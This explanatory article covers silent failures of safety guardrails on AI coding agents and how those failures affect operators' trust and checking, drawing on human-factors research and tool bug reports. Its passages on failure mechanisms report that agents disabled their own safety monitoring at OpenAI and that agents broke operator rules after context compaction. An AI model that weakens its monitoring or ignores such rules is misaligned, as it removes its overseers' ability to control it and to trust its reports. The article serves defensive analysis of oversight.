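# How silent failures of safety controls affect operator trust and compliance

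## What a silent failure is and why a quiet control is ambiguous

A safety control is any mechanism meant to prevent, block or report a harmful event, such as a smoke detector, a pressure relief valve or a spam filter. In a silent failure, a safety control has stopped doing its job and no usable signal of this reaches the operator, the person who uses or supervises the system and depends on its safety controls. Silent failures are an old problem in aviation, electric power and the process industries. They are now also a practical problem for anyone who runs AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A safety control on an AI system is usually called a guardrail.

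Suppose a programmer has a coding agent clean up a software project. The agent is allowed to delete files inside the project folder, and a guard, a short script that runs before each command, should block deletions anywhere else. On Monday, the agent tries to clear another project's directory, the guard blocks the command, and a line of red text appears. On Tuesday and Wednesday, the guard works but has nothing to block. By Thursday, the guard has stopped working, but the agent keeps running commands and the screen looks the same as it did on the previous two days.

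Guards of this kind are common in current coding tools. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code includes a sample script that inspects a command before it runs and blocks it if it contains `rm -rf`, the Unix instruction for deleting a folder and everything in it without asking. The script needs a separate program, jq, which the user has to install. Another sample script blocks edits to a list of protected files, and on macOS and Linux Claude Code cannot run it unless the user marks it as executable. So even a guard of a few lines works only while certain conditions hold, and in the running example one of them has lapsed without anyone knowing.

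The word "usable" in the definition matters. Claude Code also has a sandbox, a walled-off environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach. According to Anthropic, if the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands anyway. The protection is gone, but the operator can see the warning, so the failure is not silent. The same warning is of no use to a programmer who has gone home and left the agent running overnight, and neither is a line in a log file that nobody opens. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on where the operator is and what the operator looks at, as well as on the software.

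### The four cases

At any moment the guard either works or is broken, and the agent's next command either is or is not a hazard, which gives four cases.

| | No hazard: the agent deletes only inside the project folder | Hazard: the agent tries to delete something outside it |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard working** | Nothing on the screen. No harm. | Red text on the screen. The guard blocks the deletion. |
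| **Guard broken** | Nothing on the screen. No harm this time. | Nothing on the screen. The files are gone. |

Three of the four look alike. Only a block tells the programmer which case applies. A blank screen fits a working guard with nothing to do, a broken guard with nothing to do, and a broken guard that has just let a deletion through. The last of these may come to light later, when somebody misses the files, but it does not come to light on the screen. (The guard in the table fails open, meaning that the action goes ahead when the control breaks; one that failed closed would stop every deletion, and the programmer would notice within minutes.)

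Maintenance engineers call the kind of failure in the bottom row a hidden failure. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Guide to Developing and Sustaining Preventive Maintenance Programmes* (2009), written for military aircraft, defines it as one "not evident to the crew or operator during the performance of normal duties". The guide measures its consequence by the risk of a multiple failure, in which two or more independent failures follow one another and together do damage that none of them would have done alone. This fits the table, since a broken guard causes no loss until the agent also goes wrong, which may be much later. Phadke (2004), in *Hidden failures in electric power systems*, describes the same pattern in the protective equipment of power grids, where the failure causes no discernible change in the network, stays undetected, and can have catastrophic effects once the grid is under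 stress.

Computer scientists use the term "silent failure" differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) separates signaled failures, where a warning reaches the user, from unsignaled ones, where no warning does. Its "unsignaled failure" is close to what silent failure means here. In the paper, a "silent failure" is one where a system delivers no output at all, and a "fail-silent" system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all of that kind. That can be a desirable property, since a component that stops sending messages is often easier to deal with than one that sends wrong ones. An auditor who reads "fail-silent" in a specification should therefore not take it to mean that the control fails without warning.

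### Misses, false alarms and what quiet is worth

The table treats a working guard as perfect, but real guards are not. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) lists the four possible outcomes of an automated alarm in the terms of signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of how detectors tell signals from noise. A hit is an alarm when there is a hazard, and a miss is silence when there is one. A false alarm is a warning or a block when there is no hazard, and a correct rejection is silence when there is none. The guard in the example would produce a false alarm if it blocked a deletion inside the project folder because the path looked odd.

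A miss and a silent failure are easy to confuse. A miss is a single event, and even a working guard can produce one, for instance when the agent deletes files with a command that the script's author did not think of. A silent failure is a lasting condition in which the guard misses every hazard. After losing one directory, the programmer cannot yet tell whether the guard works but needs another rule, or stopped working at some unknown date and has protected nothing since.

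How much information is there in a quiet guard? Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the general relation for any reliable aid that sorts cases into "alarm" and "no alarm":

P(hazard | alarm) ≥ P(hazard) ≥ P(hazard | quiet)

In words, a hazard is more likely than usual after an alarm and less likely than usual while the aid is quiet. When the guard fails, the right-hand inequality becomes an equality. Suppose one command in a thousand would delete something outside the folder. The chance that a command that went through quietly is one of these is zero with a perfect guard, but one in a thousand with a failed guard, the same as with no guard. Douer and Meyer also show that an operator should demand more evidence of trouble before acting while such an aid is quiet, and less after an alarm. With a failed guard, that adjustment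 has no basis, and the programmer should be as watchful as someone working without one.

Quiet is also poor evidence about the guard itself. At the same made-up rate, a perfect guard is quiet on 999 commands in a thousand, while a dead one is quiet on all of them. Each quiet command therefore multiplies the odds that the guard is dead by 1/0.999. A programmer who starts out 1% suspicious that the guard is dead should be about 1.1% suspicious after a hundred quiet commands and about 2.7% after a thousand, provided no missing files have turned up in the meantime. A long quiet stretch therefore counts very slightly against the guard, even though it feels like a good record. In practice, the programmer doesn't know the hazard rate either and can always attribute the quiet to a well-behaved agent.

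Silence is stronger evidence of failure when a guard normally blocks often. If a working guard stops one command in fifty, rightly or wrongly, then two hundred commands in a row without a block multiply the odds that it has failed by about 57. False alarms have drawbacks, but they make a guard's failure easier to notice.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that people cannot keep watching for something that almost never happens, so designers leave the watching to an automatic alarm. This raises the question of "who notices when the alarm system is not working properly". The programmer installed the guard to avoid reading every command, but would have to read every command to catch the guard's failure by eye.

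### Reliance, alarm compliance and rule-following

The programmer's response to a quiet guard and their response to a block are different kinds of behaviour. Joachim Meyer, a researcher on how people respond to warnings, described this distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) as a possible split between two dimensions of users' trust. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer treated compliance and reliance as two forms of response to a warning system.

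Reliance here means taking no extra precautions while the control is quiet, because the operator takes quiet to mean safe. Douer and Meyer describe reliant operators as attending to other tasks and counting on the automation to alert them to problems. A programmer who answers email while the agent works is relying on the guard. Alarm compliance means taking the action a warning or block calls for, whether or not the alarm is correct. A programmer who sees the red text, stops the agent and checks what it was trying to delete is complying. Overriding the block without reading it is noncompliance. Douer and Meyer call the two responses "somewhat independent" because different factors affect them.

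Meyer's term is just "compliance". The longer term is safer because in most workplaces "compliance" means rule-following, or keeping to safety or security rules in daily work. For example, the programmer's employer might require a backup before every agent session and forbid anyone to switch guards off. A programmer could follow both rules and still rely on a failed guard all week, or respond to every block at once but never make a backup. An organisation that reports "high compliance" with its guardrails could mean either thing, and should say which.

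During a silent failure like the one in the example, the guard raises no alarms, so alarm compliance doesn't apply. That leaves reliance and rule-following, and of these, reliance exposes the files.

Other authors define these terms differently, which makes the literature harder to follow. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, use "dependence" as the wider term and connect it with trust in signals and trust in nonsignals. In recent work on AI advice, "reliance" usually refers to following the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes a traditional view in which people over-rely when they follow incorrect advice and under-rely when they do not follow correct advice. Meyer's distinction is less useful for an AI assistant that gives advice, because the assistant is rarely quiet, but it is the one to use for a guard that is quiet nearly all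 the time.

### Trust and calibration

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. They distinguish it from behaviour: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". (Their "reliance" is broader than Meyer's and covers using automation in general.) A programmer's beliefs about the guard shape their trust, and trust shapes what they intend to do, but workload, time and effort also affect whether they do it. A programmer with a deadline may doubt the guard and still not check any commands. So we can't infer trust directly from behaviour, or predict behaviour from a trust questionnaire alone.

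Calibrated trust is trust that matches how dependable the control is. Lee and See draw this as a graph with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. On Wednesday the programmer trusts a guard that works, which puts the point on the diagonal. On Thursday the guard's capability falls to nothing and the point moves left, far into overtrust, although the programmer's trust has not changed. It would be unfair to call the programmer gullible, because the trust was well placed until the guard failed without notice.

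People can adjust their trust to such a change only if they get some information about it. Lee and See sort the information that trust is based on into performance (what the automation has done and is doing), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A quiet guard gives almost no information about performance, and Monday's block shows only that it worked on Monday. The programmer can still read the script (process) and knows what the guard is for (purpose), but both look as good on Thursday as they did before.

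### Before discovery, after discovery, and beyond the failed control

The common claim that silent failures erode trust combines several questions. One is how operators behave during the silent period, the time between a control's failure and its discovery. The programmer doesn't yet know that the guard failed on Thursday, so the failure can't have lowered their trust in it. If their trust does fall during these days, something else must have caused it, perhaps a colleague's story about a similar tool. The concern for this period is that the programmer trusts the guard too much.

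Discovering a silent failure may change people's behavior in several ways. Suppose a colleague asks the following Tuesday where a directory has gone, and the programmer works out that the guard has not been working for days. The programmer may now rely on the guard less and read every deletion before it runs, but still stop at once when the repaired guard blocks something. The programmer may also become less willing to stop when it does. Misses and false alarms may not do the same damage, and experimenters have tested them separately. Rule-following could also increase or decrease, and a trust score would not show that change.

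The programmer's distrust may also spread to the agent's other controls, which are a sandbox, a list of protected files and a prompt that asks for approval before the agent sends anything. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for the degree to which trust follows the capabilities of particular parts rather than of the system as a whole. Low specificity is often a mistake, because a good control loses trust when a bad one fails. But it depends on why the guard stopped working. If an update removed a program that the script for the protected files also needs, then doubting that script is good calibration, and the programmer should check it.

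## Finding the ways a guardrail can fail without a signal

The programmer in the running example could have worked out on Monday how the guard might fail on Thursday. One way is to pick an action the guard should stop, such as a deletion outside the project folder, and follow it through each step between the agent's request and the person who should hear about it, asking what happens if that step does nothing.

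| Step | What should happen | What happens if the step does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The coding tool hands the agent's command to the guard | The guard never sees the command, and the deletion runs |
| Guard | The script reads the command and checks the path | The outcome depends on how the tool treats a check that gives no result |
| Verdict | The tool receives the answer "block" | The tool receives an empty or unreadable answer and may treat it as permission |
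| Enforcement | The tool cancels the command | The deletion runs although the verdict was "block" |
| Log | A line in a file records the command and the outcome | Nobody can reconstruct later what happened |
| Alert | Red text appears on the screen | The programmer doesn't learn of the block, or of a fault in the guard |
| Human | The programmer reads the text and acts on it | The warning stays unread until something goes missing |

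The first four steps protect the files and the last three alert someone. In a small guard, a single fault is usually enough to disable both, because the same script does the checking and produces the red text. If the script never starts, it neither blocks anything nor displays the text. Steps whose failure also disables later steps therefore deserve the most attention. For each of these, it helps to write down who would notice the fault and how. If the only answer is "the programmer, once files are missing", the step is a candidate for silent failure.

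A guardrail's verdict, enforcement and log normally agree, but they are separate steps and can differ, as they did in Patchwork, an add-on that applies policies to coding agents. According to the project's security advisory, Patchwork sent its refusals to Claude Code in the wrong format. Claude Code ignores fields it does not recognise, so it went ahead with the actions, which included reading credential files and running destructive commands. Patchwork's audit trail listed the same actions as "denied". The trail recorded the verdicts accurately, but to find out whether they had been enforced, an auditor would have had to look beyond it, for example by checking whether files were missing.

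### Five accidental mechanisms

Most accidental faults along this path happen in one of five ways: the check never runs, its error counts as a pass, it covers less than people think, its alert reaches nobody, or a change removes it.

A guard can become a silent no-op, the programmers' term for an instruction that does nothing and reports nothing, if its starting condition never matches. Claude Code runs guards as hooks, scripts that start at a fixed point such as just before a command, and users can add a condition so that a hook starts only for certain files. Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.176 list a fix for conditions on file paths, after which several documented patterns "now match correctly". One of them covers the folder where SSH keys, a kind of login credential, are usually stored. Before the fix, someone who copied that pattern from the documentation could have had a guard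 on their keys that never started. Anthropic's guide also warns that hooks attached to permission requests do not fire when Claude Code runs non-interactively, and recommends another type of hook instead. A programmer who tests a permission-request hook interactively and then schedules the agent to run overnight without a terminal loses that guard during the unattended run.

An error that the script suppresses is harder to diagnose, because the check does run. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, also passes each command to the user's hook scripts. On Windows, it put an invisible character, a byte order mark, before the data, which makes the standard code for reading it fail. Many hook scripts catch this error to avoid crashing. If the error handler then returns an empty answer, Cursor lets the command through. The user who reported the bug on Cursor's forum, in *On Windows, Cursor’s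 hook stdin JSON payload includes a UTF-8 BOM*, first suspected that helper agents were bypassing the hooks, and found the cause only by recording the raw input. Cursor confirmed the bug.

Another forum thread, *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, shows how easily this failure can be mistaken for a check that never runs. An operator had set up a hook to keep the agent out of one folder, but the agent read, listed and searched it anyway. The operator ran the same hook by hand with a sample request, got a refusal, and reasonably but wrongly concluded that Cursor never started the hook. A Cursor employee replied that the hook had been running, and that the manual test had succeeded because its input lacked the invisible character. A test checks only the steps it runs, and a sample request typed into a terminal skips the first step in the table.

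Coverage gaps arise when a guard works as designed but covers less than the operator believes. In Claude Code, the sample hook script that protects a list of files runs before the agent uses its Edit or Write tool. Anthropic notes in its guide that the agent can also change files by running shell commands, which such a hook does not check. It suggests matching shell commands as well, or scanning the whole folder at the end of each turn. Operators can find these gaps by starting from the harm, listing every tool through which the agent could cause it, and marking which of those tools the guard checks.

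Sometimes a check works but its message doesn't reach the user. Claude Code can send a desktop notification when the agent is waiting for the user, but on macOS the sample command relies on an application called Script Editor. If Script Editor lacks permission to show notifications, the command fails silently and macOS never asks the user to grant it. Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which an automated check approves or refuses actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's changelog, until 3 November 2026 nothing appeared in the main view when the check had no answer for a helper agent's action. Logs can disappear in a similar way. Until a release around the start of April 2026, setting the clean-up period for old session transcripts to zero days stopped transcripts from being saved at all, with no notice to the user.

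The last mechanism, a change that removes the check, can undo a guard that someone installed and tested properly. A hook in Cursor can return "ask", which means the user should decide. According to the documentation of agent-hooks-bridge, a third-party adapter for such hooks, older versions of Cursor then showed the user a prompt, versions from 2.4.21 silently treated "ask" as a refusal, and the 3.x versions silently treat it as permission. The first change would have annoyed people because the agent kept running into blocks, while the second makes everything run more smoothly.

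Changes elsewhere in an installation can have the same effect. In March 2026, Claude Code stopped reading the organisation-wide policy file from an old location on Windows. Anthropic listed this in the changelog as a breaking change, so there was a signal, but an administrator who missed the entry would still have an intact policy file on disk that no program reads. In November, the company added a start-up warning for organisations that send Claude Code's traffic through its gateway, a server between the tool and the model. Some of these organisations name an Amazon content filter in a header (a label attached to each request), which the gateway does not forward. Agents can also cause such changes. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

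### Written rules that nothing enforces

Many teams keep a file of instructions in the project folder, with lines such as "never delete anything outside this folder", and count it among their guardrails. If the programmer traces a deletion through the table with only such a file in place, they will find no script that checks the command, no tool that cancels it, and no log of a violation. The rule works only if the model reads and follows it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude treats these files as "context, not enforced configuration", and users who want to block an action whatever the model decides should use a hook.

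*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a 278-word rules file with a gate, a filter that blocks forbidden requests regardless of what the agent intends. Three coding agents worked on tasks that tempted them to cross a boundary, for example by using a documented web route marked "do not use". Behind the gate, agents tried to cross in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the file and twice with it, and the gate blocked and recorded every attempt. With no gate and a neutral file of the same length, forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service itself refused three of them. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because an error in Dhuri's run script put every run with the rules file at three of the four boundaries behind the gate. The study therefore can't show whether the file changes what agents do when nothing else would stop them.

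A written rule can also vanish in the middle of a session. When a conversation grows longer than a model can take in, the coding tool replaces the older part with a summary, which is called context compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how this affects rules given earlier in the conversation, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Chen ran seven models through nine scenarios, each with a rule, then a long stretch of harmless work, then a request that would break the rule. With the full conversation in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen had three other models judge 81 of the compacted runs. The tested models never broke the rule in the 18 runs where the summary had kept it, but broke it in 40% of the 63 where the summary had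 not.

Compaction raised violations of rules specific to one organisation by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms that models tend to follow anyway. In a smaller test, violations rose by 50 points when the rule was an ordinary instruction from the user, but did not rise when it was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the tool preserves. The 30% violation rate came from tests in which Chen forced the summaries to be very short. The rate fell to 7% when summaries could run to 300 words, so 30% does not predict the rate in everyday use.

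*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from longer, more realistic work. The researchers asked agents to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. In recorded sessions with real users, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but it can't recover a rule that existed only in the conversation. For the two models with the largest capacity, scores hardly changed whether compaction came early or late, so a team that watches only task performance would see nothing wrong.

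Claude Code can run a hook that puts chosen text back after every compaction. Such a hook is worth adding, but the programmer should trace it through the table as well.

### Twenty-two incidents in one agent system

The most detailed record of how long such failures last and who finds them is *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), which describes a personal-assistant system that has run on a single Mac since early March 2026. The system has around 40 scheduled jobs, uses language models from eight providers and sends its results to a person through messaging apps. By June it had 4,286 automated tests and 827 checks on its own rules and configuration. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automated indicator stayed green, and sorted them by how the error escaped notice.

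| Class in Wu's taxonomy | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A monitoring script died on a malformed character that a standard macOS tool could not handle, and stayed dead for seven days |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A component looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| Error swallowed or diluted | 5 | A daily digest failed with "Bad Gateway" for two days, because three programs in a row had dropped the real cause, a used-up quota |
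| Fabrication | 4 | A language model turned error messages into a plausible report |
| Skipped step or blind instrument | 8 | A backup to an external drive failed for 60 days |

The incident most like the programmer's dead guard belongs to the class of swallowed errors. A program that ran the system's checks read the code for each one from a specific field in a configuration file. For 67 checks, the code was in a field with a different name, so the program ran empty code for each and recorded a pass. The fault went unnoticed for months (at most about three, given the system's age), until Wu deliberately broke something to test a new check and the check still passed. Another fault in the same class made the audit count failed checks but not crashed ones, so it reported that all was well "over a pile of dead checks", in Wu's words.

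Wu gives the silent periods as 13 hours to 60 days, although the paper also describes a nine-hour outage during which three separate alarms failed. The longest failures were in places where no test ran, such as the operating system's permissions or the gap between what a configuration file listed and what was running, rather than in complicated code. In the 60-day backup failure, macOS was denying scheduled jobs access to the drive. Wu went through six wrong hypotheses before finding this, partly because macOS was also denying access to the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the system recorded as normal. Anyone following an action through the table can make the same mistake, so "no errors found" is meaningful only if the tool would have reported being denied access.

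People found about 70% of the failures by reading what the system sent them and noticing that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had never arrived. Automated tests found almost none, but Wu acknowledges that this result is partly circular, because a fault that a test had caught would never have become a silent incident. The 70% figure is rough, and may be partly due to an unusually attentive owner, who set aside half an hour a week to look at the output.

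Wu breaks nearly every incident down into three causes. The trigger is the event that sets it off, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads the damage, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing. The fabrication in the table shows how they combine. Every night, the system asked a language model to find themes across roughly 290 notes. One note contained a malformed character, which cut a request short and produced an error (the trigger). The script printed its error messages to the same channel as its results, so lines of "HTTP Error 400" went into the store of material for the final report (the amplifier). The model that wrote the report looked for a theme as usual and produced a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The fault stayed hidden because nothing checked whether the material consisted of notes or error messages,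 and the result looked like any other nightly report (the concealer). Wu calls this failing "plausible". A blank screen might have made the user suspect a fault, but this report gave the user positive evidence that the system was working.

The scheme shows where a repair should go. In the fabrication case, the most important change was a single redirection of error messages to a separate channel, which removed the amplifier. Another malformed character will eventually turn up, and every recurrence in Wu's records followed a repair that had addressed only the trigger. For the programmer, the trigger might be an update that removes jq, the amplifier might be two guards that both depend on it, and the concealer might be a screen that looks the same with or without the guards. Reinstalling jq fixes the guards for now but leaves the amplifier and concealer in place.

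Wu's figures describe one system on one operating system over eight weeks. Wu and the AI model Claude ran the system and classified the incidents themselves, with no independent check, and Claude drafted the paper. More fundamentally, the paper can include only failures that had been discovered. Any that were still silent in June are missing, so the longest silent periods may well exceed 60 days. The paper is good evidence that these mechanisms occur and can last for weeks while thousands of tests pass, but it doesn't show how often another team should expect them.

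### When the work fails and the guard does not

Researchers also use "silent failure" for faults in the agent's own work. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (September 2026), Bai, Waseem and colleagues ran seven agent systems on 150 security-related programming tasks, such as repairing a known vulnerability. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was about two years old by then. The runs produced 1,030 usable traces, each a record of one system working on one task. The researchers counted a trace as a silent failure if the code ran and passed the available functional tests but still had a security weakness. Automated analysis flagged 252 candidates, and manual review confirmed 170.

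In one case, the agent was meant to repair code that built a shell command from outside input. It added a length check, renamed some variables and left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. Of the 170 failures, 82 lacked a protection that the task required, 52 contained a weakness that the agent had introduced, and 36 had an incomplete protection. The figure of 170 out of 1,030 is not a failure rate, because Bai and colleagues chose later tasks to find further kinds of failure.

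None of this required a safety control to break. The tests worked as written but did not check security. In a silent guardrail failure, by contrast, the mechanism that should catch a bad action has stopped working, even though the agent's work may be flawless. The two problems overlap when an operator treats a test suite or an AI reviewer as a safety control. Several of the systems had a reviewer role, and 87 of the 115 failures in multi-agent systems followed patterns in which the reviewer let the weakness through. In one, the reviewer checked that the code was complete but not how it handled file paths. This is another case of the coverage gap, because the reviewer worked as designed.

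The distinction also affects how far Wu's 70% applies to guardrails, because his 22 incidents include both failures of the work, such as the invented crisis, and failures of the guards, such as the 67 empty checks. A careful reader can spot a strange report but not a guard that isn't working. A deliberate test exposed the 67 empty checks after the owner had spent months reading the system's messages and finding other problems in them.

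## Predicting what operators do while the failure is hidden

During the months when Wu's 67 empty checks were recording passes, Wu had no reason to trust them less. The programmer is in the same position on Friday, the day after the guard stopped working. Another day without missing files looks like another success for the guard, so the prediction is that trust stays level or rises while the failure is hidden, and that the programmer checks less as more such days pass.

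Some users of AI agents describe this happening to them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, conducted before an experiment with a coding agent. One user at first examined the AI's work closely but then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another went back to checking after an AI cited an article that did not exist, but people get no such reminder when a failure is silent.

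The evidence about checking is stronger than the evidence about trust, because most experimenters recorded what people detected or did, not how much they trusted the system. Some people rely little on automation even before it fails. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, describes an experiment by Riley in which students could hand a simple sorting task to an automated aid. Only 35% used it under normal conditions, and 50% when the workload was high. But use did not drop after the aid failed, and in a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it throughout the failure.

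### Complacency and divided attention

Checking too little is usually called complacency. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from aviation staff, defines it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". How operators divide their attention is a more useful explanation than the character flaw this definition suggests. An operator has several tasks, and the automated one gets whatever attention is left over. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, give attention the central role and conclude that complacency occurs in novices and experts alike and that simple practice does not cure it.

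Incident reports support the same conclusion. Gawron summarises an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 aviation incidents in which someone had lost track of the situation. The most common error was a failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation, a separate category, was less common. The programmer who stops reading commands on Friday may therefore be distracted by other work, such as email, rather than too trusting of the safety control.

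Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that the word can also put the blame in the wrong place. The software they had studied, which marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, reduced some clinicians' errors on some cases and increased others'. The harmful effects could occur even among people who said they mistrusted the software. Alberdi and colleagues suggest several ways an aid can make a person miss something when it gives no prompt. For example, false prompts may use up the time for a full search, or the person may start to demand stronger evidence before acting without a prompt. The second would apply to a programmer who does glance at the commands. The programmer might let an odd-looking path pass because it has not triggered the guard, even though the same path would be reason enough to stop the agent if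 there were no guard.

Checking less can also be the right decision. Suppose that one command in a thousand is hazardous, the made-up rate used earlier, that reading a command takes five seconds, and that each wrong deletion destroys ten hours of work. Without a guard, the expected loss is 36 seconds per command, so the programmer should read them all (assuming they would spot the bad one). If the programmer puts the chance that the guard has failed at 1%, the expected loss falls to about a third of a second, and reading takes more time than it saves. Reading becomes worthwhile again only when that chance reaches about 14%, which would take roughly 2,800 quiet commands starting from 1%.

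So a programmer who answers email on Friday instead of reading commands is acting sensibly on the evidence, even though this is complacency in the strict sense of checking automation less than its real reliability warrants. On these numbers, the programmer should still test the guard itself every day. If the programmer thinks there is a 1% chance that the guard has failed, the expected loss at 500 commands a day is three minutes a day, while a test takes thirty seconds.

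### The light that stayed green

The classic experiments used a simulated cockpit. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes one in which 24 adults did three tasks at once on one screen. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed the fuel in several tanks, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges. When a pointer drifted out of position, the automation normally lit a red warning and reset the gauge. When it missed a drift, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. Each ten-minute block contained 16 drifts. The researchers had told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

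For one group, the automation caught the same number of drifts in every block, 14 of 16 for half the group and 9 of 16 for the rest. For the other group, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. After the fourth block, the group with variable automation was catching more than 80% of the drifts that the automation missed. The group with constant automation caught far fewer, and the difference was significant from the second block onwards. Both groups had done about equally well when they watched the gauges without automation.

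Surprisingly, when the automation caught a constant number of drifts per block, people were not significantly more alert if it caught 9 and left them seven than if it caught 14 and left them two. For the final 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a total failure. The constant group then improved but still did not reach the level of the other group.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in total. Constant automation again led to much worse detection of failures than variable automation, after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either kind of automation. This is good evidence for the attention account, because if constant automation simply made people trusting, they should also have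 missed failures when they had nothing else to do.

A dead guardrail is harder to notice than the failures these participants faced. Their gauges were in plain view, and something went wrong 16 times in ten minutes, so they had plenty of practice. A guardrail may meet only one real hazard in a month, and the operator may be away when it does. It also behaves as consistently as any automation can. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could do damage even when automation was between 99% and 100% reliable, but they did not test that.

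People differ in how prone they are to complacency. Gawron describes an experiment by Prinzel and others in which 40 students monitored an automated system. Those who scored above the median on a questionnaire about complacency did worse at monitoring and tended to be more easily bored.

### When the sign of safety disappears

A designer could add an indicator that shows only while the guard is working, such as a green dot in the corner of the screen, but the operator would have to notice when it disappeared. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) tested bank customers on a similar indicator in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*. Some banks had each customer choose a picture, which then appeared above the password box. The banks told customers not to log in if the picture was missing, because the site might be forged.

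Sixty-seven customers of one bank came to a Harvard classroom building and looked up harmless details, such as the date of their last statement. Some used their own accounts, while others played a doctor with a test account. Over three logins, the researchers made the connection look less and less safe.

| What the researchers changed | Entered their password anyway | Of those using their own accounts |
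|---|---|---|
| Removed the padlock and "https" from the browser | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Replaced the customer's picture with a maintenance notice | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Showed a full-page warning that advised against continuing | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The order of the three signs was the same for everyone, so the rows don't give a fair comparison of them. Schechter and colleagues also recorded whether people entered a password, not whether they noticed anything, so a customer who saw that the picture was missing and believed the maintenance notice counts the same as one who never looked. The two are about equally bad for someone designing a guard, and plausible explanations for a missing green dot are easy to find.

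*Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* (Patrick, 2007) argues that the study overstates how often people ignore such signs. Nearly all the participants were students, they were in a university room with a list of tasks to finish, and research participants tend to do what the researchers seem to want. People who worried about their banking privacy may also have dropped out before the study began. The role-players took significantly more risks than the people using their own accounts, which supports part of this objection.

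A later study, Lee and Bauer's *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, avoided several of these problems. Lee and Bauer recruited 482 people online to try out a simulated bank from their own computers, in most cases over at least five days. On the last login, a maintenance image replaced the security picture, and 73% entered their password. That is well below 97%, but a safety control that works for about a quarter of its users is still poor. Lee and Bauer also describe an experiment by Herzberg and Margulies in which about 60% of users detected a forged login page. Those users were taking computer science courses and could earn bonus points for spotting attacks, and the researchers left out the 26% who had not tried.

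Lee and Bauer found that people who had logged in only twice were no more likely to react to the missing picture than people who had logged in five times. This result does not fit the prediction that people check less with each uneventful day, but the difference between two logins and five is small compared with months of daily use.

### A coding agent whose mistakes passed the checks

Dissanayake and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the programmer's situation, with 36 people, most of whom rated themselves as intermediate Python programmers. Each person completed six short tasks by asking a coding agent to write a function. Before submitting the work, they had to run automatic checks and get a pass. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. They could also read and edit the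 code, run it with their own inputs, and ask the agent questions.

The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, defective code that failed the checks for another, and defective code that passed them for the third. In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges, and its code passed the checks even though it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. None of the checks broke during the experiment, so this was a coverage gap and not a dead guard. But the participant, like the programmer on Thursday, saw a control indicate that all was well when something was wrong.

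Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and in 18 of 35 in the second. One task had no usable result. Nearly all participants did some checking of their own, and the table shows where it fell short.

| Silent-defect tasks in which the participant... | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| did anything beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| examined something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
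| produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| fixed it | 10 | 18 |

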